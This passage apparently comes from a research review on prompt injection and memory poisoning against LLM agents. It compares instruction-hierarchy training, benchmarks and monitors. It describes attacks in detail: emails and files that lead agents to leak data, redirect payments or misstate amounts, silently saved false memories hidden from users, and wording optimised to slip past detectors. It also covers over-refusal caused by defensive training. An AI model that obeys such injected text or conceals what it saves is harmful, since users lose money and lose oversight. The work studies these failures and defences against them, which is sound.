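*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) divides lower-ranking instructions into aligned and misaligned ones. An aligned instruction shares the rules or goals of the instructions above it. For example, an assistant that a developer has set up to sell cars should speak Spanish if a customer asks it to. A misaligned instruction opposes the higher ones or is unrelated to them, as when the customer asks about an equation from fluid dynamics. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction where it can, and otherwise refuse.

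The researchers made training examples for both aligned and misaligned instructions. For aligned instructions, a model wrote a request with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it into those parts. The researchers placed the parts at different levels of the ranking and trained the target model to answer as if the whole request had come from the developer. For misaligned instructions, they mostly trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking text. They used another model to write injections for web search results, and rewarded it for confusing the target model.

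For browsing and tool use, however, Wallace and colleagues dropped the distinction and treated every instruction the model encountered as misaligned. They describe this as something to refine later. This approach would work poorly for a notes folder, because it teaches a model to disregard text like an invoice rule fetched by a tool.

The researchers applied the recipe to GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared it with a version trained the same way but without the ranking examples. Resistance improved on all the main tests, by up to 63%. It also improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training, including injections through tools other than the browser.

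The trained model followed harmless instructions almost as well as the comparison model on most tests. It did worse on two, one with innocent questions about the system prompt and the other with innocent requests worded like attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected more data to fix this. All their over-refusal tests used requests that a user types, so they don't show how many useful instructions in documents the model had learned to ignore.

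### Training against over-refusal

Two years later, another OpenAI team built a training set with a specific guard against over-refusal. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, begin with a formal rule. Let *B*<sub>0</sub> be all possible responses, and let *C<sub>i</sub>* be the responses that satisfy the *i*-th role, counting down from system through developer and user to tool. Then:

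*B<sub>i</sub>* = *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ∩ *C<sub>i</sub>* if the two sets have any response in common, and *B<sub>i</sub>* = *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub> otherwise.

Under this rule, the model follows a lower-ranking instruction unless doing so would break a higher one. This is more permissive than the 2024 rule, which treated unrelated instructions as misaligned. Read literally, the more permissive rule has the same gap as the many-tier ranking described earlier. Nobody has forbidden outside copies of the consultant's reports, so the model would follow the template's line.

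Each training task has a high-ranking instruction, such as never to reveal a certain PIN, and a short program that checks whether the response obeys it. An attacker model writes a lower-ranking message to get the model in training to break the instruction, tests it on that model, and revises it within a fixed budget. The attacks therefore get harder to resist as the model improves.

A model could pass many of these tasks by refusing whenever a password comes up. To prevent that, Guo and colleagues added tasks in which a harmless request looks forbidden and refusing counts as failure. In one, the higher-ranking message contains a password and a statement that it isn't confidential.

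They trained GPT-5-Mini on the full set and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R:

| Measure | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Average resistance across 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, an outside injection test | 88% | 91% |
| Harmless requests handled, IH-Challenge tasks | 79% | 100% |
| Harmless requests handled, TensorTrust tasks | 91% | 90% |
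| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

The team then repeated the training without the tasks meant to prevent over-refusal. Average resistance rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the share of harmless requests handled fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness in safety-sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. The comparison is good evidence that much of the over-refusal in this kind of training is avoidable.

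The drop in preferred chat answers, however, suggests that the training made the model less useful in ways the over-refusal tests didn't capture. The perfect score on the internal injection test was also against a fixed set of attacks. When Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts, the attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against GPT-5-Mini-R. Having a second copy of the model check each response lowered that to 7.1%.

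### Agents that choose their own tools

Some earlier tests of instruction ranking gave the model a tool result that the researchers had prepared. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) did this in some of its tool tests, using emails, calendar entries, files and web pages. In the rest, the model chose which tools to call in simulators that stored the effects of each call. A coding agent encountered the injected instruction in a project's introductory file, a shopping agent in a product description, and a health support agent in a support ticket. Each agent had to read that text to do the user's task.

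The researchers ran 2,323 conflicts five times on each of 32 model configurations. A model passed if it kept to the higher-ranking requirement. The average was 84.6% when a user's message conflicted with the system prompt, but only 69.6% when a tool output conflicted with the user's request. Some models did much better on one than on the other:

| Model | User against system | Tool output against user |
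|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (medium reasoning) | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (reasoning) | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |

A developer who saw that Grok 4.20 respected the system prompt might therefore trust it too much with the consultant's saved emails.

Models also resisted some kinds of instruction much better than others. They resisted 94.0% of requests to close other people's support tickets and 86.8% of requests to reveal details of another ticket, but only 45.4% of instructions in the tool output to misreport its contents and 45.9% of those to answer in another language. If these results carry over to the consultant's folder, models would resist the template's line about an outside address fairly well. An instruction in the supplier's email to misstate an amount in a summary would be more likely to work.

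But models should sometimes follow formatting instructions in files. When a file asks for a disclaimer at the end of the answer and the model adds one, IH-Benchmark counts this as a failure because the user didn't ask for it. The consultant, however, chose her template so that a file could dictate the format of her reports. A model that ignored all instructions in files could do very well on these conflicts and still be unable to use the template. McCauley and colleagues distinguish content supplied for a task from authority delegated to govern it, and their tool tests cover only supplied content.

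They also ran tasks with no conflict, and models passed 98.3% of those that used tools. The tool outputs in these tasks contained no injected instructions, so the result shows that the models could do ordinary work, but not that they would follow useful directions in a document. In a sample of 10,000 passing answers from the tool conflicts, a judge model rated 79.0% as completing the user's task fully and 16.8% as completing it substantially, so few passes came from simply refusing.

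A detailed warning about tool outputs in the system prompt raised the average pass rate on tool conflicts to 76.2%, from 63.4% with no warning. The benefit varied widely by model. Grok 4.20 went from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite went from 31.6% to only 35.2%.

### The same email as information and as an order

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, use a slightly different order:

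system ≻ user ≻ conversation history ≻ tool

They also argue that a message is an instruction or data only in relation to the rest of the conversation. In their formalism, a message *m* in a context *C* has an instruction part, ψ<sub>I</sub>(*m*, *C*), and a data part, ψ<sub>D</sub>(*m*, *C*).

In their example, an outsider emails to ask when a company will release its next model, and the system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the company. If the user asks for a summary of new emails, the question is data, and the summary should mention it. If the user asks the assistant to respond to new emails, the question becomes an implied instruction to reveal the date, which conflicts with the system prompt. The client's remark in the consultant's transcript also changes from data to an implied instruction when the consultant asks the assistant to carry out the action points.

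The model should follow every part of an instruction that doesn't conflict with a higher-ranking one. Kariyappa and Suh count an action as conflicting if it goes beyond what the higher-ranking parties authorised. This closes the gap in Guo and colleagues' rule, because a request to send a report to one client doesn't authorise sending a copy to someone else. The model then has to judge how far an authorisation extends, which is harder than looking up a rank.

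A model can overlook a relevant instruction, rank the instructions wrongly, or reason correctly and still give an answer that breaks the rule. To find out which of these happens, Kariyappa and Suh put a system rule at the start of a conversation and a conflicting user request at the end, with zero, four or eight harmless exchanges in between. At each distance they used 541 conflicts over formatting rules and 1,860 over safety rules. They tested Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and had a judge model read the written reasoning behind each failure. That reasoning is useful evidence but may not record everything that led to the answer.

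Failures generally became more common as the distance between the instructions grew. On formatting rules, Qwen's failures were mostly ranking errors when the instructions were close together, but more of them came from overlooking the system rule as the instructions got farther apart. On safety rules, Claude's failures mostly came at the last step. In one such failure, a model wrote in its reasoning that it must not reveal an access code, then included the code in a description of its instructions.

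A smaller experiment shows the effect of distance more starkly. The system prompt told Gemma to respond only in English, and the final message asked for French. Gemma followed the system prompt 61.7% of the time when one exchange separated the two, and never when eight did. Yet when the researchers asked it whether the final message conflicted with an earlier rule, it almost always answered correctly. A model could similarly become less likely to follow the consultant's invoice rule if the harness loads it once at the start of a long session.

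Kariyappa and Suh turned this ability to check into a fix that needs no further training. An input monitor, which is a second run of the same model, reads the conversation in parallel and looks for a conflict. If it finds one, the harness discards the draft, adds a warning and restarts the answer. An output monitor reviews the finished draft and has the model rewrite it if necessary. The output monitor cut formatting failures by 81% to 99% in Gemma, Claude and GPT-5.3. The better monitor for GPT-5.3 cut successful attacks by only 45% when the attacker could revise its message up to eight times.

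The monitors slow the assistant down and raise false alarms. In a test with Gemma, the input monitor added 17% to the median response time and the output monitor added 48%. On compatible formatting instructions, Gemma's monitors warned unnecessarily at most 0.2% of the time and GPT-5.3's at most 2.4%, but Claude's did so 12.2% and 13.9% of the time. With either monitor, Gemma's success on compatible tasks stayed within about half a percentage point of its original 98.4%. A false alarm doesn't always ruin an answer, but Gemma had too few of them to show how much Claude's would reduce its success.

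The simulated environment AgentDojo scores both an agent's usefulness and its security, so it shows when a defence works by making the agent do less. Kariyappa and Suh found that either monitor reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemma there from 3.69% to zero, while the share of user tasks completed under attack stayed at about 90%.

### What the companies report

AI companies publish injection results in system cards, which describe a model's safety tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives figures from an August 2026 update. In direct attacks, where the attacker plays the user, GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack other models, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect attacks, which reach an agent through material such as emails, web pages, uploaded files or code, succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol,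 and 3.32% and 2.94% against the other two versions, Terra and Luna. These rates are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, so they don't measure how often real users are harmed. Sol's indirect rate is about 75 times its direct rate, a much wider gap than the average in IH-Benchmark.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5, from July, are lower. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack on the browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 rates the model no more capable overall than Fable 5, so resistance to injection doesn't simply rise with general ability.

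Zero successes in 129 scenarios doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of possible ones, a true rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successes about 5% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents had a success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, in a test that allowed 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic calls the later Mythos 5.1 its most robust model up to then on an outside test of indirect injection. However, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes the model's acceptance of claims of authorisation it can't verify as a relative weakness in its general behaviour. A stored note that the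 user has already approved a payment would be such a claim.

In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, recent versions of Google's Gemini resisted nearly all the attacks from a public competition but not those from the swarm of attack agents.

### Many attempts, and one note read many times

A low rate per attempt can still mean a high risk if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

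1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

For three of the rates in these studies, the formula gives:

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.4% (human attacks on GPT-5-Mini-R) | 3.9% | 18.2% | 55.1% |
| 3.77% (indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol) | 31.9% | 85.4% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. Guo and colleagues' human attackers made an average of about 52 attempts per task against GPT-5-Mini-R. The formula predicts success on 19% of tasks, but they succeeded on 11.7%. This is partly because some tasks got many more attempts than others, and probably also because some tasks were much easier to break. The gap is larger for a computer-use agent running Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that without extra safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt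 and 78.6% by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, they would have passed 78.6% by the eighth.

This makes the Gray Swan result for Opus 5 hard to interpret. A success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts could mean that every target has about a 0.13% chance of failing on each attempt, or that 2% of targets fail almost immediately and the rest don't fail. The second possibility matters more for a saved file, because the model reads the same words each time.

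An attacker can change the wording after each failure, but the line in the consultant's template stays the same, so most of what determined the previous outcome is unchanged when the assistant rereads it. Suppose 1,000 people each save a different hostile line and run 50 sessions, and 2% of all sessions end in a leak, for a total of about 1,000 leaks. If every reading were independent, about 636 people would have at least one leak. If each line either always worked or never did, 20 people would have a leak in every session and the other 980 would have none.

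Ten uneventful sessions are presumably some evidence that a file is harmless, but less than ten independent tests would be. Each session tests the note somewhat differently, because the rest of the context changes even when the note doesn't. McCauley and colleagues found that the wording of the user's harmless request affected whether a model obeyed the injected text. MiniMax M2.5 passed 51.2% of tool conflicts when the user named a tool to use, and 63.2% when the user described the result they wanted. A new model version might also obey a line that earlier versions ignored.

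Unlike a template, an inbox can receive new wording with each email, so a stranger who keeps writing to the consultant gets something closer to repeated attempts.

### From tool output to the user's own files

Very little of this evidence concerns text that a harness loads as standing context. Wallace and colleagues put their attacks in user messages, web results and other tool outputs. Guo and colleagues mostly tested user messages that conflicted with a higher-ranking rule, and used tool outputs to test injection in agents. Kariyappa and Suh used chat messages and AgentDojo's tool results. OpenAI also defines an indirect attack as one in which the hostile text arrives through a tool.

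IH-Benchmark comes closest to testing third-party text in a user's standing context. Some of its hostile text was in emails, calendar entries and files, which people keep. But the model always received that text as tool output, so the tests didn't cover a file that arrives in the system prompt or the user's message.

The results therefore apply best to a harness that fetches the consultant's notes with a tool when a task needs them. There, a strong recent model would probably ignore the template's line about the outside address, but a weak one might well follow it.

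Better training on the ranking protects the user from tool outputs, but it could give a stranger's words more influence if the harness loads the folder under the user's label or in the system prompt. He et al. argue that models learn to trust privileged roles even from ordinary training data, because those data consist largely of conversations in which the model does what the system prompt says. Explicit training on a ranking strengthens this habit. If the template's line arrived as the consultant's own request, a model that ranked its sources perfectly would follow it more reliably than one that ranked them poorly, unless a system rule conflicted with it.

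There is even less evidence on over-refusal. Guo and colleagues show that training can make a model harder to manipulate without making it refuse many more of the harmless requests that users type. None of the four papers measured whether the model still follows a useful rule that a tool fetches from the user's own notes, such as the consultant's invoice rule. Some of this training could well teach a model to ignore that rule.

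A suitable test would put her invoice rule and the template's line in the same folder, load the folder by each route in turn, and count how often the model obeyed each one. The test would also need to run over several sessions. McCauley and colleagues limited each test to a single user request and left longer interactions for a separate study. In one group of their tests, a project file contains an instruction to save a claim to the coding agent's memory, and the agent fails if it complies. The test ends before any later session in which the agent would read the claim back as one of its own notes.

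## What happens when third-party text is saved to memory

A saved claim can do damage in that later session. By then, the email or web page it came from may be gone, and the claim appears among the model's own notes. Four studies from 2026 followed third-party text from one session into later ones. Their results suggest that saving a text often removes whatever protection the user got from its low authority.

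### Meeting a text, keeping it and acting on it

Suppose the consultant's assistant checks her inbox and reads the supplier's email asking for payment into a new account. At that point it has only encountered the request. It retains the request if it saves a note that this supplier's payments go to the new account, and acts on it if it puts that account into a payment summary a month later. The assistant could also read the email and save nothing, or save the change but still ask her before using it.

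Many memory systems don't load every note into every session, so the harness also has to retrieve the note before it can have an effect. The chance that a text changes a later task is then roughly:

P(retained) × P(retrieved, if retained) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

If each factor were 80%, the product would be about 51%. Researchers often report only one factor or the product of some, so their headline figures are hard to compare.

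Early work on memory attacks assumed the attacker had more access than a stranger who sends an email. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two examples. AgentPoison (2024) inserted malicious records directly into an agent's memory or the documents it searched, which assumes the records are retained. MINJA (2025) induced the agent to write the records itself, but the attacker had to be able to query the agent. The consultant's supplier can't do either of these things. In the newer studies, the attacker usually controls only something the agent reads, such as an email, a document or a web page.

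### Rules that outlive their source

MemHarmBench, published in November 2026, places 24 attack templates in each of 12 settings, such as email, finance and health, for a total of 288 cases. The injection is indirect in 192 cases. In the other 96, the attacker's rule arrives as a task instruction from a collaborator with few privileges. In one indirect case, an expense record names Northstar Travel as the recipient of a reimbursement, and an imported note tells the agent to name Harbor Clearing in future summaries. The researchers remove the note, start a new session and ask for a routine expense summary. If the summary names Harbor Clearing, the agent has adopted the rule. The benchmark measures only the agent's decisions, since no money moves.

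Wang and colleagues ran every case three times on OpenClaw and Claude Code, pairing each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The indirect cases came out as follows, with 576 runs per row:

| Agent and model | Rule retained | Adopted, of retained rules | Adopted, of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5 | 83.3% | 75.00% | 62.5% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.0% | 76.39% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, GPT-5 | 91.7% | 62.50% | 57.3% |
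| Claude Code, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3% | 59.38% | 49.5% |

The third column shows the benchmark's headline result, adoption in 59.38% to 76.39% of eligible cases, meaning runs in which the agent had retained the rule. The last column divides the same successes by all the runs. Runs without a retained rule count as failures for the attacker there, because the researchers didn't start a second session in those runs.

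Even the last column probably overstates the danger of a file that the agent merely comes across, because the task in the first session explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention. The agent also usually got one more prompt before the session ended if it hadn't saved the rule. The consultant would be in a similar position if she told her assistant to adopt her downloaded template and remember it. She would mean the layout, but the assistant could also save the line about the outside address.

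Two of the benchmark's 12 attack objectives closely resemble items in her folder. Across the four combinations of agent and model, the agents adopted a retained rule an average of 80.40% of the time when it changed where copies of records should go, and 77.90% of the time when it changed the destination of a transaction.

A user would have trouble noticing most of these failures. In 55.71% of the eligible indirect runs, averaged over the four combinations, the agent adopted the attacker's choice, completed the task and behaved normally, without looping or contradicting itself. To catch the error, the consultant would have to check the account number, a detail she relies on the assistant to handle.

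In a separate test with a newer model, Claude Haiku 5.5, the measured effect of the saved text varied considerably with the denominator. Claude Code read a seller's page with an instruction to remember to rank the seller's product first, although that product had the lowest score. The agent retained the rule in 144 of 240 cases (60%) and later ranked the product first in 102 of the 240 (42.5%). Among the 144 cases with a retained rule, it ranked the product first in 96 (66.7%). In the other six cases where it ranked the product first, the researchers had found no retained rule, so their check missed some of the page's influence.

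Both rates are correct. The 42.5% rate is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to let an assistant read a strange page, and the 66.7% rate is for someone who finds a strange rule already in the assistant's memory.

### Saving what nobody asked the assistant to save

The task in MemHarmBench invited the agent to save something. WhisperBench, the benchmark in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), has no such invitation. Each of its 108 cases has an inbox of ordinary emails and one email from an attacker. Either the user asks the agent to check the inbox, or a scheduler starts the check in the background while the user is away. The attacker wants the agent to save a false fact or preference, say nothing about it and rely on it in a later session.

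The attack, MEMGHOST, uses a small language model that the researchers trained to write these emails. It practised on a simulated agent, but it could send each real target only one email and got no feedback. An attack counted as a full success only if the agent saved the false memory, gave no sign of it in its reply and later behaved as the attacker wanted. The rates below are shares of all 56 cases that the researchers had kept out of training:

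| Agent and model | Background check | User asks for a check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Code SDK, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |

Neither of these models saved the false memory in response to five simple handwritten attacks, which contained explicit instructions to save something silently and sometimes to ignore earlier instructions. MEMGHOST's emails made the claim look like something a good assistant would note down. This fits Ye and colleagues' suggestion that models have memorised what attacks look like. An assistant could plausibly note down the supplier's email too, whether or not it is honest.

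The way Zhang and colleagues chose their cases somewhat inflates these rates. They began with 200 candidates and kept the 108 in which a false memory, planted directly, changed the behaviour of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, so the benchmark leaves out false memories this agent would have ignored. But the selection doesn't affect how readily the agents saved the claims. OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 saved them in about 95% of cases.

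*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, May 2026) tested retention on more models. It paired 700 documents, such as news articles, legal filings and code, with false memories about the user. The user asked an ordinary question about the document, which contained a reusable piece of attack text meant to get the false memory saved. In one design, the model wrote memories itself with a tool. In the other, a separate memory manager read the conversation and decided what to keep.

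When the model wrote its own memories, it saved false preferences and beliefs in 64.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 99.8% (GPT-5.5) of cases. It saved false memories meant to change an agent's actions, such as where it uploads files, in 6.5% (Sonnet) to 97.0% (GPT-5.4) of cases. Rates were lower for all six models when a separate manager wrote the memories. For false preferences, the rate fell to 13.6% with Sonnet and 75.0% with GPT-5.5. In manual checks on commercial assistants, most attempts to get false memories saved also succeeded.

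Sonnet's resistance seems to come partly from its training, since it stayed fairly resistant to the action memories in harnesses modelled on other companies'. GPT-5.5 depended more on the harness. It saved nearly everything in a harness modelled on ChatGPT's, but less in those modelled on Claude's and Gemini's, which present documents and memory tools differently. A company could therefore make the same model much safer or more dangerous by changing only its harness.

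### How a note loses its source

The false memories in *Hidden in Memory* are worded as facts about the user. One records that she wants a liability clause left out of finished offer letters. The note doesn't mention the stranger who wrote it. Pulipaka and colleagues also found that models usually paraphrase what they save, so the stranger's wording may be lost too.

A summary written in good faith can do the same to the client's remark, and the saved memory then doesn't show in a later session that the consultant never agreed to send the list.

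This is a serious problem for the view that authority depends on who wrote the text, because the assistant wrote both notes. OpenAI's ranking gives the assistant's own messages no authority. Applying that to saved notes would be safe, but it would also deny authority to a note that correctly recorded the consultant's invoice rule. To treat the two notes differently, the model needs a record of whose words each one came from, and the summary may have left that out.

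Summarising sometimes loses the instruction as well. This happened in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark that Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues published in November 2026. It compares five memory systems on 155 sequences of tasks built from AgentDojo's work, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The researchers add one instruction to one tool result, usually in the first task. The instruction might tell the agent to email someone or transfer ten dollars. After every task, the memory system processes a record of what happened. Before the next task, the harness retrieves memories and places them in front of the user's request.

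Mem0, a memory system that uses a model to extract facts from each session, kept some trace of the instruction in only 60.75% of runs. The other four systems kept a trace in at least 97.85%. But Mem0 wasn't filtering by author, so it could drop the user's invoice rule just as it dropped a stranger's instruction.

MemoryDojo also gives some idea of whether a model is more or less likely to follow an instruction once it comes from memory. The first column below shows how often an agent using GPT-5.6-Luna obeyed the instruction in the task where the agent first encountered it. The second shows how often the agent obeyed in later tasks for which the memory system had retrieved the instruction.

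| Memory system | Ordinary wording: when met | Ordinary wording: when retrieved | Optimised wording: when met | Optimised wording: when retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 25.3% | 23.4% | 19.4% | 47.1% |
| Graphiti | 23.1% | 23.2% | 4.3% | 30.4% |
| Letta | 24.2% | 23.6% | 25.8% | 64.1% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% | 13.9% | 9.7% | 29.3% |
| Memora | 23.1% | 23.7% | 24.7% | 32.1% |

With ordinary wording, the agent was about as likely to obey the instruction when it was retrieved from memory as when it first arrived as tool output in four of the five memory systems. The researchers then had another model revise the wording for each system, using the results of practice runs. With the revised wording, the agent obeyed the instruction more often when it was retrieved from memory than when it first arrived in all five systems, and more than twice as often in four of them.

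The comparison is imperfect because the later tasks differ from the first one, and an agent that has already obeyed once may find a record of that in memory and treat it as precedent. The optimisation also targeted later effects, not immediate ones. Still, nothing in these results suggests that saving a stranger's instruction to memory made the agent more cautious about it, and a determined attacker could make the agent less cautious.

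### Getting back into the context

A retained note does nothing until the harness loads it. The five systems in MemoryDojo stored the instruction at fairly similar rates, but they differed much more in how often they brought it back. These are the results for optimised wording with GPT-5.6-Luna, over 93 runs with 709 later tasks between them:

| Memory system | What it stores | Retrieved, of later tasks | Obeyed, of later tasks | Obeyed at least once, of runs |
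|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes on each session | 93.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | A graph of people, things and relations | 30.6% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | A core that always loads, plus searchable archives | 72.2% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 71.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | Facts linked to the original sessions | 92.8% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

Graphiti stores whole sessions but returns only short facts about how things are related. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, it had stored the instruction word for word but left it out of the facts it returned. Memora, by contrast, may find a harmless fact and then return the whole session it came from, including the instruction.

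Retrieval also depends heavily on what the user asks for. In *Hidden in Memory*, the memory manager retrieved the false memory for 90% to 98% of later requests related to it, compared with 3% to 18% of unrelated requests. Once the memory was in context, the models used it in 42% to 85% of related conversations and 60% to 89% of related agent tasks, but in at most 17% of unrelated conversations or tasks. This is bad for the consultant, because the template's line would tend to be retrieved when she asks for a report, which is when it applies.

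Unrelated work weakens the effect only slowly. In a smaller MemHarmBench test, Claude Code encountered a rule once and then completed zero, two or four ordinary sessions before the test task. It adopted the rule in 42, 39 and 36 of 120 cases, respectively, with GPT-5, and in 30, 27 and 24 of 120 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In each series, nine cases stopped showing the effect by the fourth session and three began to, a net loss of five percentage points.

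In MemoryDojo's longest sequences, which have 60 tasks, the instruction's effect faded in four of the five systems, but with Letta the agent was still obeying it in about 15% of tasks more than 30 tasks later. Letta's core memory loads every time, so an instruction stored there is loaded no matter how many newer notes there are. When the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, the agent obeyed the instruction less often in every system. With Letta it never obeyed, perhaps because the existing memories kept the instruction out of the core. With Memora it obeyed in only 5.3% of later tasks, but at least once in 45.2% of runs. The per-run figure matters more if the instruction is to transfer funds, because a single transfer can do the harm.

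An instruction in memory can also spread to other notes. If the agent obeys it, the system saves a record of that task too and may then hold several notes that support the instruction. With A-MEM and optimised wording, 62.8% of the retrievals that contained the instruction included one of these later notes, and 13.3% contained only later notes. Deleting the original note may therefore not remove the instruction.

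If authority depends on where the user keeps the text, a memory store shouldn't count as a place for instructions. The assistant writes most of it and the user rarely reads it, so its contents are closer to unread correspondence than to a file she set up. But some harnesses give memories more authority than her own messages, as OpenClaw does by putting the long-term memory file in the system prompt. An attacker can exploit this. MEMGHOST's training gave full credit for getting a claim into a file that always loads, and one-fifth credit for getting it into a file the agent would have to search.

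In WhisperBench, Zhang and colleagues replaced the memory files with Mem0's searchable database, but this didn't help much. Background attacks still succeeded 85.7% of the time on both OpenClaw and Hermes, another personal agent. A supporter of the location view would do better to separate the files by who can write to them. The user's own instruction file, which the assistant can't edit, would keep her authority, and anything the assistant saved would load with less authority.

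### Why the rates differ

The four studies measure different parts of the process, under conditions that help the attacker to different degrees:

| Study | How the text came to be saved | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The task asked the agent to adopt a convention | Later tasks after a retained rule | 59.4–76.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | The agent chose to save a claim from an email | All cases, if the reply also hid the save | 48.2–87.5% for the two models above |
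| Pulipaka and colleagues | The assistant chose to save a claim from a document | All cases with a related later request | 41.0–73.9% in conversations, 3.0–66.0% in agent tasks |
| Yang and colleagues | The system processed every session | All later tasks, with optimised wording | 9.3–46.3% for GPT-5.6-Luna |

MemHarmBench's rates would be lower if they included runs in which no rule was retained, and WhisperBench's would be higher if they also counted attacks that the agent's reply revealed. MemoryDojo's rates are low mainly because its later tasks are ordinary and often have little to do with the instruction, whereas WhisperBench's test questions are designed to bring out the false memory.

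None of the four studies tested the strongest systems available in late 2026, which would probably do better, given how much resistance to ordinary injection has improved. MemHarmBench's main results come from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. WhisperBench and *Hidden in Memory* used models from the first half of 2026 or slightly earlier, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. MemoryDojo used GPT-5.6-Luna, and MemHarmBench ran an extra test with Claude Haiku 5.5. Both models are more recent, but they are smaller.

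The size of the improvement is hard to predict because the model and the memory system interact. In MemoryDojo, GPT-5.4-mini followed the optimised instruction in 48.7% of later tasks with Memora and 4.9% with Letta. The newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna, followed it less often with Memora (29.8%) than with Letta (46.3%). A developer couldn't tell from one combination how another would behave.

### Letting only the user trigger a save

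One proposed protection is to let the assistant write to memory only when the user has typed a request for it. An email containing an instruction to remember something would then have no effect on memory, and neither would a document that makes a claim look worth remembering. If the consultant asked for a summary of her inbox, the assistant would summarise the supplier's email and save nothing.

A developer can put such a rule in the system prompt, where the model may fail to follow it, or build it into the harness. The harness would then withhold the memory tool unless the user's message contained a request to save, so no wording in an email could get around the rule.

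*Hidden in Memory* tested a similar prompt-based defense, which told models not to form memories from outside content. A plain instruction stopped every attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but GPT-5.5 still saved 94.6% of the false preferences. An automatically refined version lowered the rate to 1.2% for GPT-5.5 and 6.2% for Kimi K2.6. When the attacker could adapt to the refined instruction, those rates rose to 15.2% and 64.6%.

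Combining the plain instruction with marks around the outside text worked better. With both in place, four of the six models saved at most 3.0% of the false preferences under adaptive attacks. GPT-5.4 still saved 26.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 56.4%, so developers would have to test the defence on the model they use.

Under both the plain and refined instructions, the models still saved things when users directly asked them to. But that check covered only direct requests, so it doesn't show how many useful memories the assistant would lose if it could no longer save anything it noticed by itself. Suppose the consultant corrects the date format in three reports and expects the assistant to remember. Under a strict rule, it would do so only if she asked. ChatGPT would have to stop synthesizing old conversations in the background, and Claude Code would have to stop keeping notes by default.

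The rule also has a gap, because it controls what triggers a save but not what goes into the note. If software had enforced it, the rule would have stopped the attacks in WhisperBench, where the user had asked only for an inbox check or hadn't asked for anything. It would have done little in MemHarmBench, where the task asked the agent to adopt a convention. If the consultant types a request to remember the action points from a meeting, the client's remark can go into memory on the consultant's authority. Text that she pastes into her message could also contain a request to save, which the harness might mistake for her own.

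A stricter rule would be to save only what the user said in her own words. Another option is to show her each new note with its source before saving it. Like other confirmations, this would work best if the harness used it only for a few kinds of note, such as those about payments, recipients and permissions.

Defences meant to recognise the attack did badly in WhisperBench. A detector that screened incoming emails missed 91.59% of MEMGHOST's emails. A system that reviewed the agent's whole record of actions missed 93.46% of attacks on OpenClaw and 40.38% on the Claude Code agent. A model trained to ignore instructions in outside data still saved the false memory 49.07% of the time.

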